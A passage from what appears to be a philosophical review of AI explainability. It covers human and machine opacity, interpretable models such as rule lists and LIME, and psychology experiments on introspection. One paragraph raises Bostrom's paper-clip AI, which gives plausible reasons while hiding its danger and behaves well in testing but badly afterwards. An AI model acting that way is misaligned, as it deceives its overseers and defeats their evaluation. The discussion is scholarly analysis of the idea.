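So an accurate model can leave decisions no better than before. Judging models by their results, as London does, therefore gives some reason to want explanations, but it does not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually fall short, and recommends giving opaque systems supporting roles in which a person can still explain the final decision without referring to the system.

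London's argument also applies less well to lending than to medicine. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, so both gain from an accurate diagnosis. A credit model that predicts defaults accurately serves the lender, but an applicant whom it wrongly rejects may need an explanation to contest the result.

### Whether a stated reason binds the one who gives it

Peters accepts that people often misreport why they decided something, but he thinks the first premise overlooks how stating a reason affects what they do afterwards. On a view that philosophers call mindshaping, a person who states a reason also takes on a commitment. Other people hold her to it, and she tends to bring her thinking and conduct into line. Suppose a recruiter rejects someone for lack of work experience and soon afterwards makes decisions that don't fit that reason. Her colleagues will criticise her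 for being inconsistent rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days.

The separate explanation tools that Peters had in mind, such as LIME, cannot change the models they describe. He imagines a model for predicting reoffending that relies on ethnicity. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the tool falsely reports that age was the deciding factor, and its report will stay false until a programmer notices. If a human official decided in the same way and gave the same reason, she might start considering age because she had said she did, and her report would gradually become more accurate. Peters also rejects the third premise, because the tool's output only looks like the kind of reason people give. He thinks this is dangerous, since people have learned to trust those who give reasons and may extend that trust to software whose stated reasons cannot shape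 its decisions.

His evidence includes experiments in which people unknowingly defended a choice they had not made and often stuck to it afterward. This suggests that giving reasons changes what people do later. But it is awkward support, because the reasons that influenced their later behavior had nothing to do with their original choice.

Peters also argues that an opaque intuition can have a respectable origin. A doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to say why, because she has forgotten the rules she once learned step by step, which her profession had examined. He admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

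Defenders of parity have good answers to some of this. Self-regulation affects only later decisions, so it does nothing for the applicant who has just received a false reason. Because others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, Peters infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. But to notice an inconsistency, somebody has to see many decisions by the same person. An officer could cite a short employment history when she dislikes an applicant, and overlook it when she doesn't, for years without anyone noticing.

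In his solo paper *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli asks only that explanations of a model predict its outputs no worse than people's explanations predict their decisions. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict. He concludes only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. This refutes the claim he attributes to Zerilli and colleagues, that people never are. But their advice to regulators could rest on a weaker claim, such as that people and machines are about equally transparent in most cases.

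Peters assumed that one system decides and another explains, with no effect on the first. That assumption does not hold for many current language models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, one word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next fragment. If a model assessing a loan file writes that the applicant's recent move is irrelevant because she moved for work, that sentence can make it less likely to refuse her over the move. Even a reason given after a decision can affect later answers in the same conversation. Experiments are needed to find out how often the models' stated reasons affect their answers.

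The self-regulation he describes also has to last beyond a single case. The recruiter carries her commitment to the next applicant. A language model that receives the next file in a new conversation has the same weights as before and no trace of what it wrote about the last one, unless somebody supplies its earlier reasons or trains it on them. A bank could record the model's reasons, include the relevant ones with each new application and flag any decision that conflicted with them. Those reasons would then constrain the model's later decisions, but the bank, rather than the model, would be enforcing them.

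Without some such arrangement, a model might give a sensible reason for its decision on every file but follow no consistent policy across them. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) argues that explanations should be unified as well as reliable, and that nobody wants an inventive AI that offers new principles whenever its user dislikes the old ones. A tester could measure consistency by recording the reason a model gives for refusing one applicant, giving it new files in which that reason does or does not apply, and counting how often its decisions match the reason. Doing the same with loan officers would supply the comparison that Peters found missing. The model would be easier to test, since a tester can show it a thousand altered copies of one file and it won't remember the previous copy.

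### Institutions and justifications

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objected in 2021 that the comparison between minds and neural networks is atomistic, because it compares one brain with one machine and ignores the social arrangements in which people reason. A judge hears both sides, follows precedent and writes down her reasons, and a higher court may overturn her. The public accepts the decision of a court rather than of a judge acting alone, and the court's checks can make up for some of the judge's weaknesses. Maclure can therefore grant the first premise for a person thinking alone and still object to the second. Peters points out that this seems to concede that a lone human and a lone machine would be equally opaque.

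Maclure wants the law to require any organisation that automates decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities to show that it can explain and justify those decisions. He derives this duty from John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise power over citizens owe them a justification that citizens could accept as free and equal. The duty falls on the organisation, so interpretable software is only one way to meet it, and Maclure thinks social and institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones.

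Zerilli and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that appeals are narrower than people suppose, because higher courts seldom revisit a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and often have to give permission before an appeal can go ahead. Research they cite suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. They also doubt that groups are good at telling a sound justification from an empty one, and mention a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone push in at a photocopier if she added "because I have to make copies". That experiment is poor evidence about parole boards, because the empty reason helped someone with a few pages to copy but did no better than giving no reason for someone with a large pile.

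Their better reply is that Maclure unfairly compares a committee with a machine on its own. A committee is also more transparent than a single person, so the fair comparison is between a committee and a machine that works within one. This reply is correct, but it concedes much of Maclure's position because it makes the organisation answerable for the explanation.

Others think institutions should ask whether anyone can defend a decision instead of asking what produced it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved somebody to act, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. They note that an American federal appeals court looks for legal errors and checks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what truly moved her. They would treat models similarly, so that people could trust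 a reliable system whose use was ethically justified even if nobody could explain its outputs. To show that transparency is not enough, they imagine a simple and fully open formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, a flaw that would rightly make people who understood the formula trust it less.

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* defends a similar position in law. It argues that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, because human motives are hidden too.

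A decision that nobody properly considered can still have a good justification. Suppose a lender refuses one applicant in ten at random and has software write each of them a letter explaining why. Nearly every file contains some weakness, so the letters could cite sound reasons for refusal. An audit of the lender's results might expose the scheme, and Babic and colleagues do require reliability, but no single letter would reveal anything wrong. Even if the letters were well reasoned, the applicants could still complain that they never received due consideration, because nothing in their files affected the decision.

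A defender of parity could say that the officer who dislikes unshaven men gives them no due consideration either, while a learned model at least puts every applicant's facts through the same calculation. It is harder to say whether a calculation can amount to considering someone's case. At a minimum, consideration requires that the facts an applicant submits can change the outcome. This is easier to check for a model than for an officer, because one can alter the file and run the model again.

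### Hill's objection from familiar minds

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that a machine can be as transparent as a person but denies that this settles how transparent it ought to be. He therefore disputes the fourth premise, that the standard depends on the stakes alone. He argues that people tolerate not knowing how others think because they have a fair idea of what others might do. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, and he calls their hidden processes "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". Learned models come from very different data, have different goals, and change quickly.

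His most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No unconscious motive would lead a human official to do that. If such an AI could give a plausible, human-sounding reason for each step, its explanations would meet the human standard and help conceal the danger.

Hill makes the same point about discrimination. People have learned to look for the usual human prejudices, but a model could disadvantage a group through a combination of inputs that nobody has thought to check. When Zerilli and colleagues reply that people are biased too, they answer only the worry that machines will copy existing prejudice. Hill does not think this is a double standard, because he would also not want to entrust decisions to a new kind of human whose minds were as varied and changeable as AI systems.

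*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* suggests that familiarity helps partly because people know the social norms and habits around a human decision. They can often use this knowledge to work out an explanation that the decision-maker could not have given. For example, a loan applicant who knows how lenders in her town treat people with her accent may understand why she was refused better than the loan officer does. Her experience would not let her do the same with a neural network.

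However, "uniform" is a doubtful word for the contrast. Two loan officers may well disagree about a file, whereas a credit model with fixed weights gives the same file the same score every time, and a tester can run a million invented files through the model before a lender uses it. "Safe" is also doubtful, because familiar prejudices have done harm for centuries.

The larger problem with Hill's argument is that needing more assurance about models does not mean needing more explanation from them. Zerilli and colleagues already want close monitoring of performance when the stakes are high. In lending, comparing error rates across groups, as Cofone and Strandburg propose, could reveal a new form of discrimination. In the paper clip case, however, a system might behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards. Some knowledge of its internal process would add information that a record of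 good results could not, so Hill's objection is strongest for the systems least like a credit model.

### Design faults and features without names

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue that people should ask more of algorithms than of one another in two kinds of situation.

In one, the design of the system is at fault. They discuss Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018 and killed 189 people. Its software relied heavily on one sensor to measure the angle of the nose. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance could say that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This is accurate as a practical reason, but it omits what everyone needed to know, which is that the designers had allowed a single broken sensor to have disastrous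 effects.

The example counts against the conclusion that practical reasons are enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh also dispute a supporting remark by Zerilli and colleagues, that nobody had argued that algorithms could be made more transparent than people. Engineers can often inspect and alter a program's design, which is hard to do with a brain. People are also more responsible for what they can control. So where a clearer account is feasible at a reasonable cost, the default should be to demand it. Human behaviour sometimes calls for a design-level explanation too, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, but such explanations are often unavailable for people. A footnote mentions another possible reason to treat people and machines differently, which is that only people have a right to privacy.

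The Boeing software was a conventional program with human-written rules, so the case does not show that anyone could explain a learned model as clearly. It also involves an unusual sort of question. When a pilot makes a fatal mistake, investigators look beyond his stated reasons to his training and how much he had slept. Zerilli and colleagues could say that serious accidents call for this kind of inquiry whoever caused them, and that practical reasons are still the right explanation for people affected by ordinary decisions. They would have to soften their general preference for practical reasons over innards, but they could keep the fourth premise.

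The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, and it threatens the third premise. They imagine a network that classifies 1,200-pixel pictures by whether they contain a dog. One of its learned features is x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this feature. A tool might correctly report that the answer would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, but this may not be true of the next picture. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps to predict what a system will do, so by his test the network has no practical reasons to report. A tool could offer an approximation in familiar words, but nobody could check it against the feature itself.

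A person who recognises a dog cannot say much about how she does it either, so people and models may be more similarly opaque in this example than Günther and Kasirzadeh suppose. The example is also less troubling for a credit model, whose inputs are things like income and debt. They conclude that people should fall back on explanations of the network's design, but that would not help an applicant who could not understand such an explanation. If no intelligible reason is available for a decision that matters to her, a more natural conclusion is that the lender should have used a different model.

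Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, takes the thought about unnameable features much further. Her main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Unlike an earlier version, which had learned from human games, it began with random moves, played against itself and surpassed human players within days. Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, argues that deep learning builds its own abstractions from data, that people at present have no adequate mental representations of these abstractions, and that the abstractions do not need any. She calls this "incommensurability", a term from the philosophy of science. If she is right, the third premise fails for deep networks in general, because a practical reason would describe the network's operations in terms that do not properly apply to them.

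Zerilli and colleagues answer this in their original paper. They claim only that beliefs and desires are useful summaries of very complicated neural activity, not that they are literally present in the brain. So human reasons aren't stated in terms of neural activity either, and people still manage to use them.

Incommensurable things can still be compared. The term comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit that measures both exactly. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side, and anyone can calculate this ratio to as many decimal places as they need. A description of a network in human concepts might likewise be inexact but good enough for a particular purpose, provided that someone can find out how large the error is.

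AlphaGo Zero is also the most favourable case for Fazi, since it never saw a human game. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and it would be surprising if none of our concepts influenced them. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi argues that these models construct "a representational world within" and do not refer to the world outside. Even so, an inner world built from human sentences might overlap a good deal with ours, and researchers can only find out how much by examining particular models.

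## The view that opacity can and should be designed out

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, rather than opaque ones, when the stakes are high. She says the hope of explaining opaque models afterwards gives developers an excuse not to build readable ones. Her position differs from both sides of the dispute over equal opacity, which accept the opaque model and argue about what explanation should come with it.

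Computer scientists often use "explanation" for a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Her main argument is that any such explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because a perfect imitation would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, one refused applicant in ten may get a false account, and applicants can't tell whether their own is false.

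Even an imitation that matched a model's every output could rely on different information from the original. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal record, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that does not take race as an input.

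Her argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but less well against explanations of a single decision, as one of her own examples shows. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent missed payment together with a high share of overdue accounts. The lender can tell a refused applicant just the condition that applied. This explanation is far shorter than the model, but it is exactly right and enough to account for the refusal. The lender can give it because the model is a list of conditions, and a neural network contains no such list.

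### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the explanation tool that Peters discusses. They agree with Rudin that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim instead for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near one case. LIME makes many altered copies of that case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original, and reports the inputs with the largest weights.

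Suppose a model takes two numbers about a person, a and b, and computes a score, f(a, b) = a × b. At (0.9, 0.1) the score is 0.09. Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score, while raising b by 0.1 adds 0.09. A tool that works like LIME would therefore fit something close to 0.1a + 0.9b − 0.09. On this account, raising b increases the score nine times as much as raising a by the same amount.

For a person at (−0.9, 0.1), raising b by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.09, so the tool would fit roughly 0.1a − 0.9b + 0.09. Each formula gives the effect of b correctly near its own point but incorrectly at the other. The mistake is easy to miss because the first formula gives the second person's score correctly, as −0.09, and fails only when b changes. At (−0.9, 0.2), the formula gives 0, but the model gives −0.18.

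The model applied the same rule to both people, "multiply a by b", which is shorter than either explanation. Someone who read both explanations might conclude that it had used different rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's behaviour curves sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user. LIME can still be useful to developers. In one of their tests, a model sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the model was relying on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheist examples. A developer looking for faults needs only a good lead because she can check it by other means, which a refused applicant usually cannot do.

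### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the researchers refused to try them on patients. A separate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

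The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it but worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received better care and so appeared to be at lower risk than they were. The researchers chose logistic regression, a weighted sum like the small credit model, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

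Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It uses a separate curve to show how each fact about the patient affects risk, along with a few charts for pairs of facts, and adds the results together. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.843, random forests (which combine many decision trees) 0.846, and the readable model 0.858. The neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model sacrificed little, if any, accuracy compared with the neural network.

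This model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time the pattern was visible. It also showed lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these patterns, which may have the same cause. A doctor can delete or redraw the term behind such a pattern. But the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, so the doctor has to supply the corrected risk from her own knowledge.

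Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to predict patients' outcomes under the care they actually get. A reader can see the pattern in the model, but must know how hospitals treat asthmatics to tell whether it is dangerous.

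### The rule list and COMPAS

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. In the main test the penalty was 0.005, so adding a rule was worthwhile only if it corrected the predictions for about 30 more of the roughly 6,200 people in the training data. The program also proves that no other list built from the same set of conditions achieves a lower total of error and penalties on those data.

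They used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would face a new criminal charge within two years. A typical result reads:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

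Lists like this one were right 66.5 per cent of the time on people outside the training data, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, most forms will contain an error. With 130 answers and independent mistakes, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one.

Neither method is impressive. About 46 per cent of the people in the data faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 per cent of the time. The comparison is also slightly unfair to COMPAS, which gives a score from 1 to 10. Angelino and colleagues followed ProPublica in counting every score of 5 or more as a "yes", which ignores the difference between a 5 and a 10.

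A larger caveat is that COMPAS is not a learned model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it easily if its owner published it, so its opacity is the kind Burrell traced to secrecy. The match with COMPAS therefore shows that courts are paying for a secret tool they don't need, but not that a short list can replace a complicated learned model. The lists also did as well as random forests on the same data, which is better evidence for such a replacement.

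The list and COMPAS also made similar errors by race, both wrongly predicting a new charge more often for black people than for white people. With the list, anyone can see a likely reason. It uses age and prior offences, and the black defendants in these records were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). People can therefore debate whether a court should use prior offences in this way.

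### Choices that a readable model does not show

The four-line list above does not show how its makers chose what went into it. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age bands with five, dividing young people more finely. They left race out of most of their tests after finding that the best lists never used it. They also had to use a new charge as the measure of reoffending, and new charges depend on whom the police arrest. These are the conditions of emergence that Amoore wants people to ask about.

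The choice of list is also partly accidental. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. Seven runs gave the list above or one very close to it. The other three added a rule that predicts "yes" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a "no" from most of the runs and a "yes" from the rest. Rudin regards this instability as an advantage because experts can choose whichever good model makes most sense to them, though the 24-year-old might reasonably ask who made that choice and why.

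Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues applied their method to hospital readmissions. The model used nearly 4,000 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. They could show the six terms that added most to a particular patient's risk, but nobody could review the whole model as a doctor can review the pneumonia model, so another pattern like the asthma one might go unnoticed.

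Readers can misjudge much smaller models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a formula with either two or eight inputs, shown to some people with its weights and to others as a black box. Its predictions were the same in every version.

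In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the model's two-input formula were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't make better use of its advice. The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on the screen. The numbers probably distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference nearly vanished.

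The participants were members of the public recruited online, and each worked through about two dozen apartments at most. Rudin's examples mostly involve experts who study a model at length before anyone uses it. The experiments therefore give reason to doubt that a loan officer with a readable formula will catch its mistakes during a working day, but we can learn little from them about a medical team that spends a month checking every curve.

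### Accuracy and readability

Many engineers think a readable model must be less accurate. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, treat this trade-off as something experts have observed. They survey 132 methods for working around it by extracting readable rules from opaque models. Those rules are explanations in Rudin's sense, so her argument about faithfulness applies to them too.

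Rudin calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains when to expect a simple model to match a complicated one. Some outcomes, such as loan defaults and new arrests, are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can have different outcomes. A complicated model then tends to fit chance patterns in the training data and loses its advantage on new cases. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not noisy in this sense, and large neural networks do far better than simple models at such tasks.

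This makes an accurate simple model likely for noisy data but doesn't guarantee one for any given dataset. Rudin's practical examples are encouraging. Entrants in a 2018 credit-scoring competition were told to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well and one won a prize. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, the methods they tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Power engineers could comment on a readable model, and their comments improved accuracy by exposing errors in the data.

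Recent comparisons mostly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) reports tests of three opaque and three readable methods on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up many decision trees, came first on six. The best readable method was within 0.02 of it on five of those six, but scored 0.878 against XGBoost's 0.942 on the other. The gaps between readable methods were sometimes much wider. On one dataset logistic regression scored 0.358 and the new readable network 0.955, so a developer who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance they would lose by choosing a readable model.

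*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes readable versions of a large network that makes predictions from tables. On 55 datasets, their average accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable version without the readable part. They are less fully readable than a rule list, because a user can see how much weight each known case received in a prediction, but a neural network still determines which cases count as similar. In both studies, the researchers were testing their own method, and Rudin herself warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than rival ones.

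Making a model readable can lengthen training rather than reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which search for the simplest possible model take much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, no readable method was reliably best, and none of the measured dataset properties predicted which one to choose, so a developer has to try several.

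On noisy data in tables, a readable model is usually at most a couple of points less accurate than a black box, but occasionally the gap is much larger. London's worry that patients will suffer because a hospital preferred a simpler model applies to those occasional cases. Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable methods were. The milder rule suits the evidence better, because nobody can know the size of the gap without measuring it, and people may disagree about how large a gap justifies an opaque model. It would also force companies to measure the gap, which many have little reason to do when they make money by selling a secret score.

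### Large models

None of this provides a readable substitute for a large language model. Nobody has written a rule list that can summarise a contract or answer a letter, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate work on language and images. A lender can still score applicants with a readable model instead of its language model. But if the language model extracts the readable model's inputs from applicants' documents, part of the opacity has only moved to an earlier step.

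For images, Rudin suggested a compromise. Her group built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures of, for example, a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, and the comparisons actually determine the answer. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not why it calculated that they were similar.

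Other researchers leave the large model unchanged and try to explain it by studying its internal steps. Circuit tracing, for example, follows an output back through the steps that produced it. Like Rudin, these researchers are dissatisfied with explanations that only imitate a model's behaviour. But a rule list is attractive because it is guaranteed to be both the model and the explanation, and their methods can't offer that guarantee. Any description of a large network that a person could read must leave out most of the network, so someone has to test whether the description is faithful.

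## How well people know the reasons for their own decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people's accounts of their own decisions are faithful by changing something that might affect a decision, then comparing its effect on what people choose with the reasons they give. These experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and says she did so because of his high credit use. One claim is that people have no access to their mental processes, in which case she could not observe how his credit use, or anything else, led her to refuse. A stronger claim is that people also lack access to the contents of their minds, in which case she would not know what she believed or felt about him, or which option she had picked. The most modest claim is that people have some access to both and are sometimes wrong about both.

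### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case that people cannot observe their own mental processes. They accepted that a person knows more than any observer about her own sensations, feelings and plans, but denied that she can observe how one thing in her mind leads to another. An acquaintance of theirs, trying to explain how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He had reported a thought he had along the way, but he still couldn't say how he had retrieved the name.

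"Telling More Than We Can Know" (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered, usually with a worried glance. In a similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, people also chose the right-most one disproportionately often.

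In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name the first detergent, or example of some other category, that came to mind. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, such as "ocean-moon" for Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

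People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

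Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own reactions by judging what would plausibly cause such a reaction, using theories they share with those around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because of the people there has probably asked himself why anybody enjoys parties, then checked that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. His answer may well be right, but an outsider could have given the same one.

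Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things, such as whether the file described the applicant as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, to measure how much each changed the readers' judgements of her. The readers then rated how much each had influenced four judgements, and outsiders who never saw the file guessed how much influence each would have. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

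| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows which facts ought to count, and very inaccurate about what influenced their other judgments. The outsiders were accurate and inaccurate about the same judgments. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

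Professionals seemed to do better at explaining their decisions. In earlier studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say at least roughly how much weight they gave to each piece of information. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since these people could recall the rules they had learned. If so, a loan officer's account will be most reliable where her bank has a written policy, and a colleague who knows the policy could give the same account. It will be least reliable about influences that no policy mentions, such as whether she read a file first or last.

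### Objections to the 1977 method

Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their studies. They looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have suspected that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking foolish. Nobody interrupted participants during a decision or coached them to observe their own thinking, so the studies can't show that accurate reports are impossible.

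Early critics objected that the 1977 article never defined the processes to which people supposedly lack access, and that it used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the crisis centre experiment, they found clear evidence of access. The correlations in the table are fragile because each rests on only five points, one for each thing the researchers varied. They also compare averages, and because each reader saw only one version of the file, nobody knows how much the spilled coffee changed any particular reader's opinion. A reader's report could be right even if the average report was wrong. Likewise, a shopper who picked the right-most stockings might have picked the same pair wherever it was on the table.

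*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) makes a more basic objection that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair. The pair's position affects this process, but she could observe the process without discovering that cause.

This seems right for the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson detected the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, and no single shopper could make that comparison. But somebody affected by a decision may care a great deal about its causes. Suppose a loan officer can describe every step of her thinking but does not know that an applicant's accent made his answers sound evasive to her. Her description may be accurate, but it leaves out what the applicant most needs to hear.

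The 1977 experiments therefore support only part of the claim about processes. People often don't know which influences changed their decisions, and they give a plausible explanation instead. The experiments don't show that people can never observe how they decide, and Nisbett and Wilson held that people do have access to mental contents.

### Choice blindness

People should find it easier to know which option they have just chosen than why they chose it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the pairs, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three of those six times, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the photograph they had rejected.

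People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of the 354 trials that had one, or 13 per cent. Including people who later said they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those with a few seconds, but people were no more likely to notice a swap between very different faces than between similar ones. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same with jam and tea. People detected no more than half of the swaps, even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped for bitter grapefruit.

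Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as praising a woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn, so the original choice had left some trace. Independent raters compared these explanations with those for unswapped photographs and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

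Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent their ordinary explanations. The similarity between invented and ordinary explanations doesn't establish this, but it does mean that a listener cannot use confidence or detail to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present face-swapping as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which in their view many people cited but no research programme pursued. But the method tests something different, because swapping the faces did not alter what led anyone to prefer one. It showed that people can be wrong about which option they chose moments earlier, and then give reasons for a choice they never made. This supports only the modest claim that people are sometimes wrong, since those who noticed the swap, and those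 whose reasons still fitted the original face, evidently had some access to what they had chosen.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an older experiment with a similar result. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice whether to write tended to change their minds, but when the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. An official who explains a decision after changing her mind could make the same mistake in good faith.

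### Guided recall of a choice

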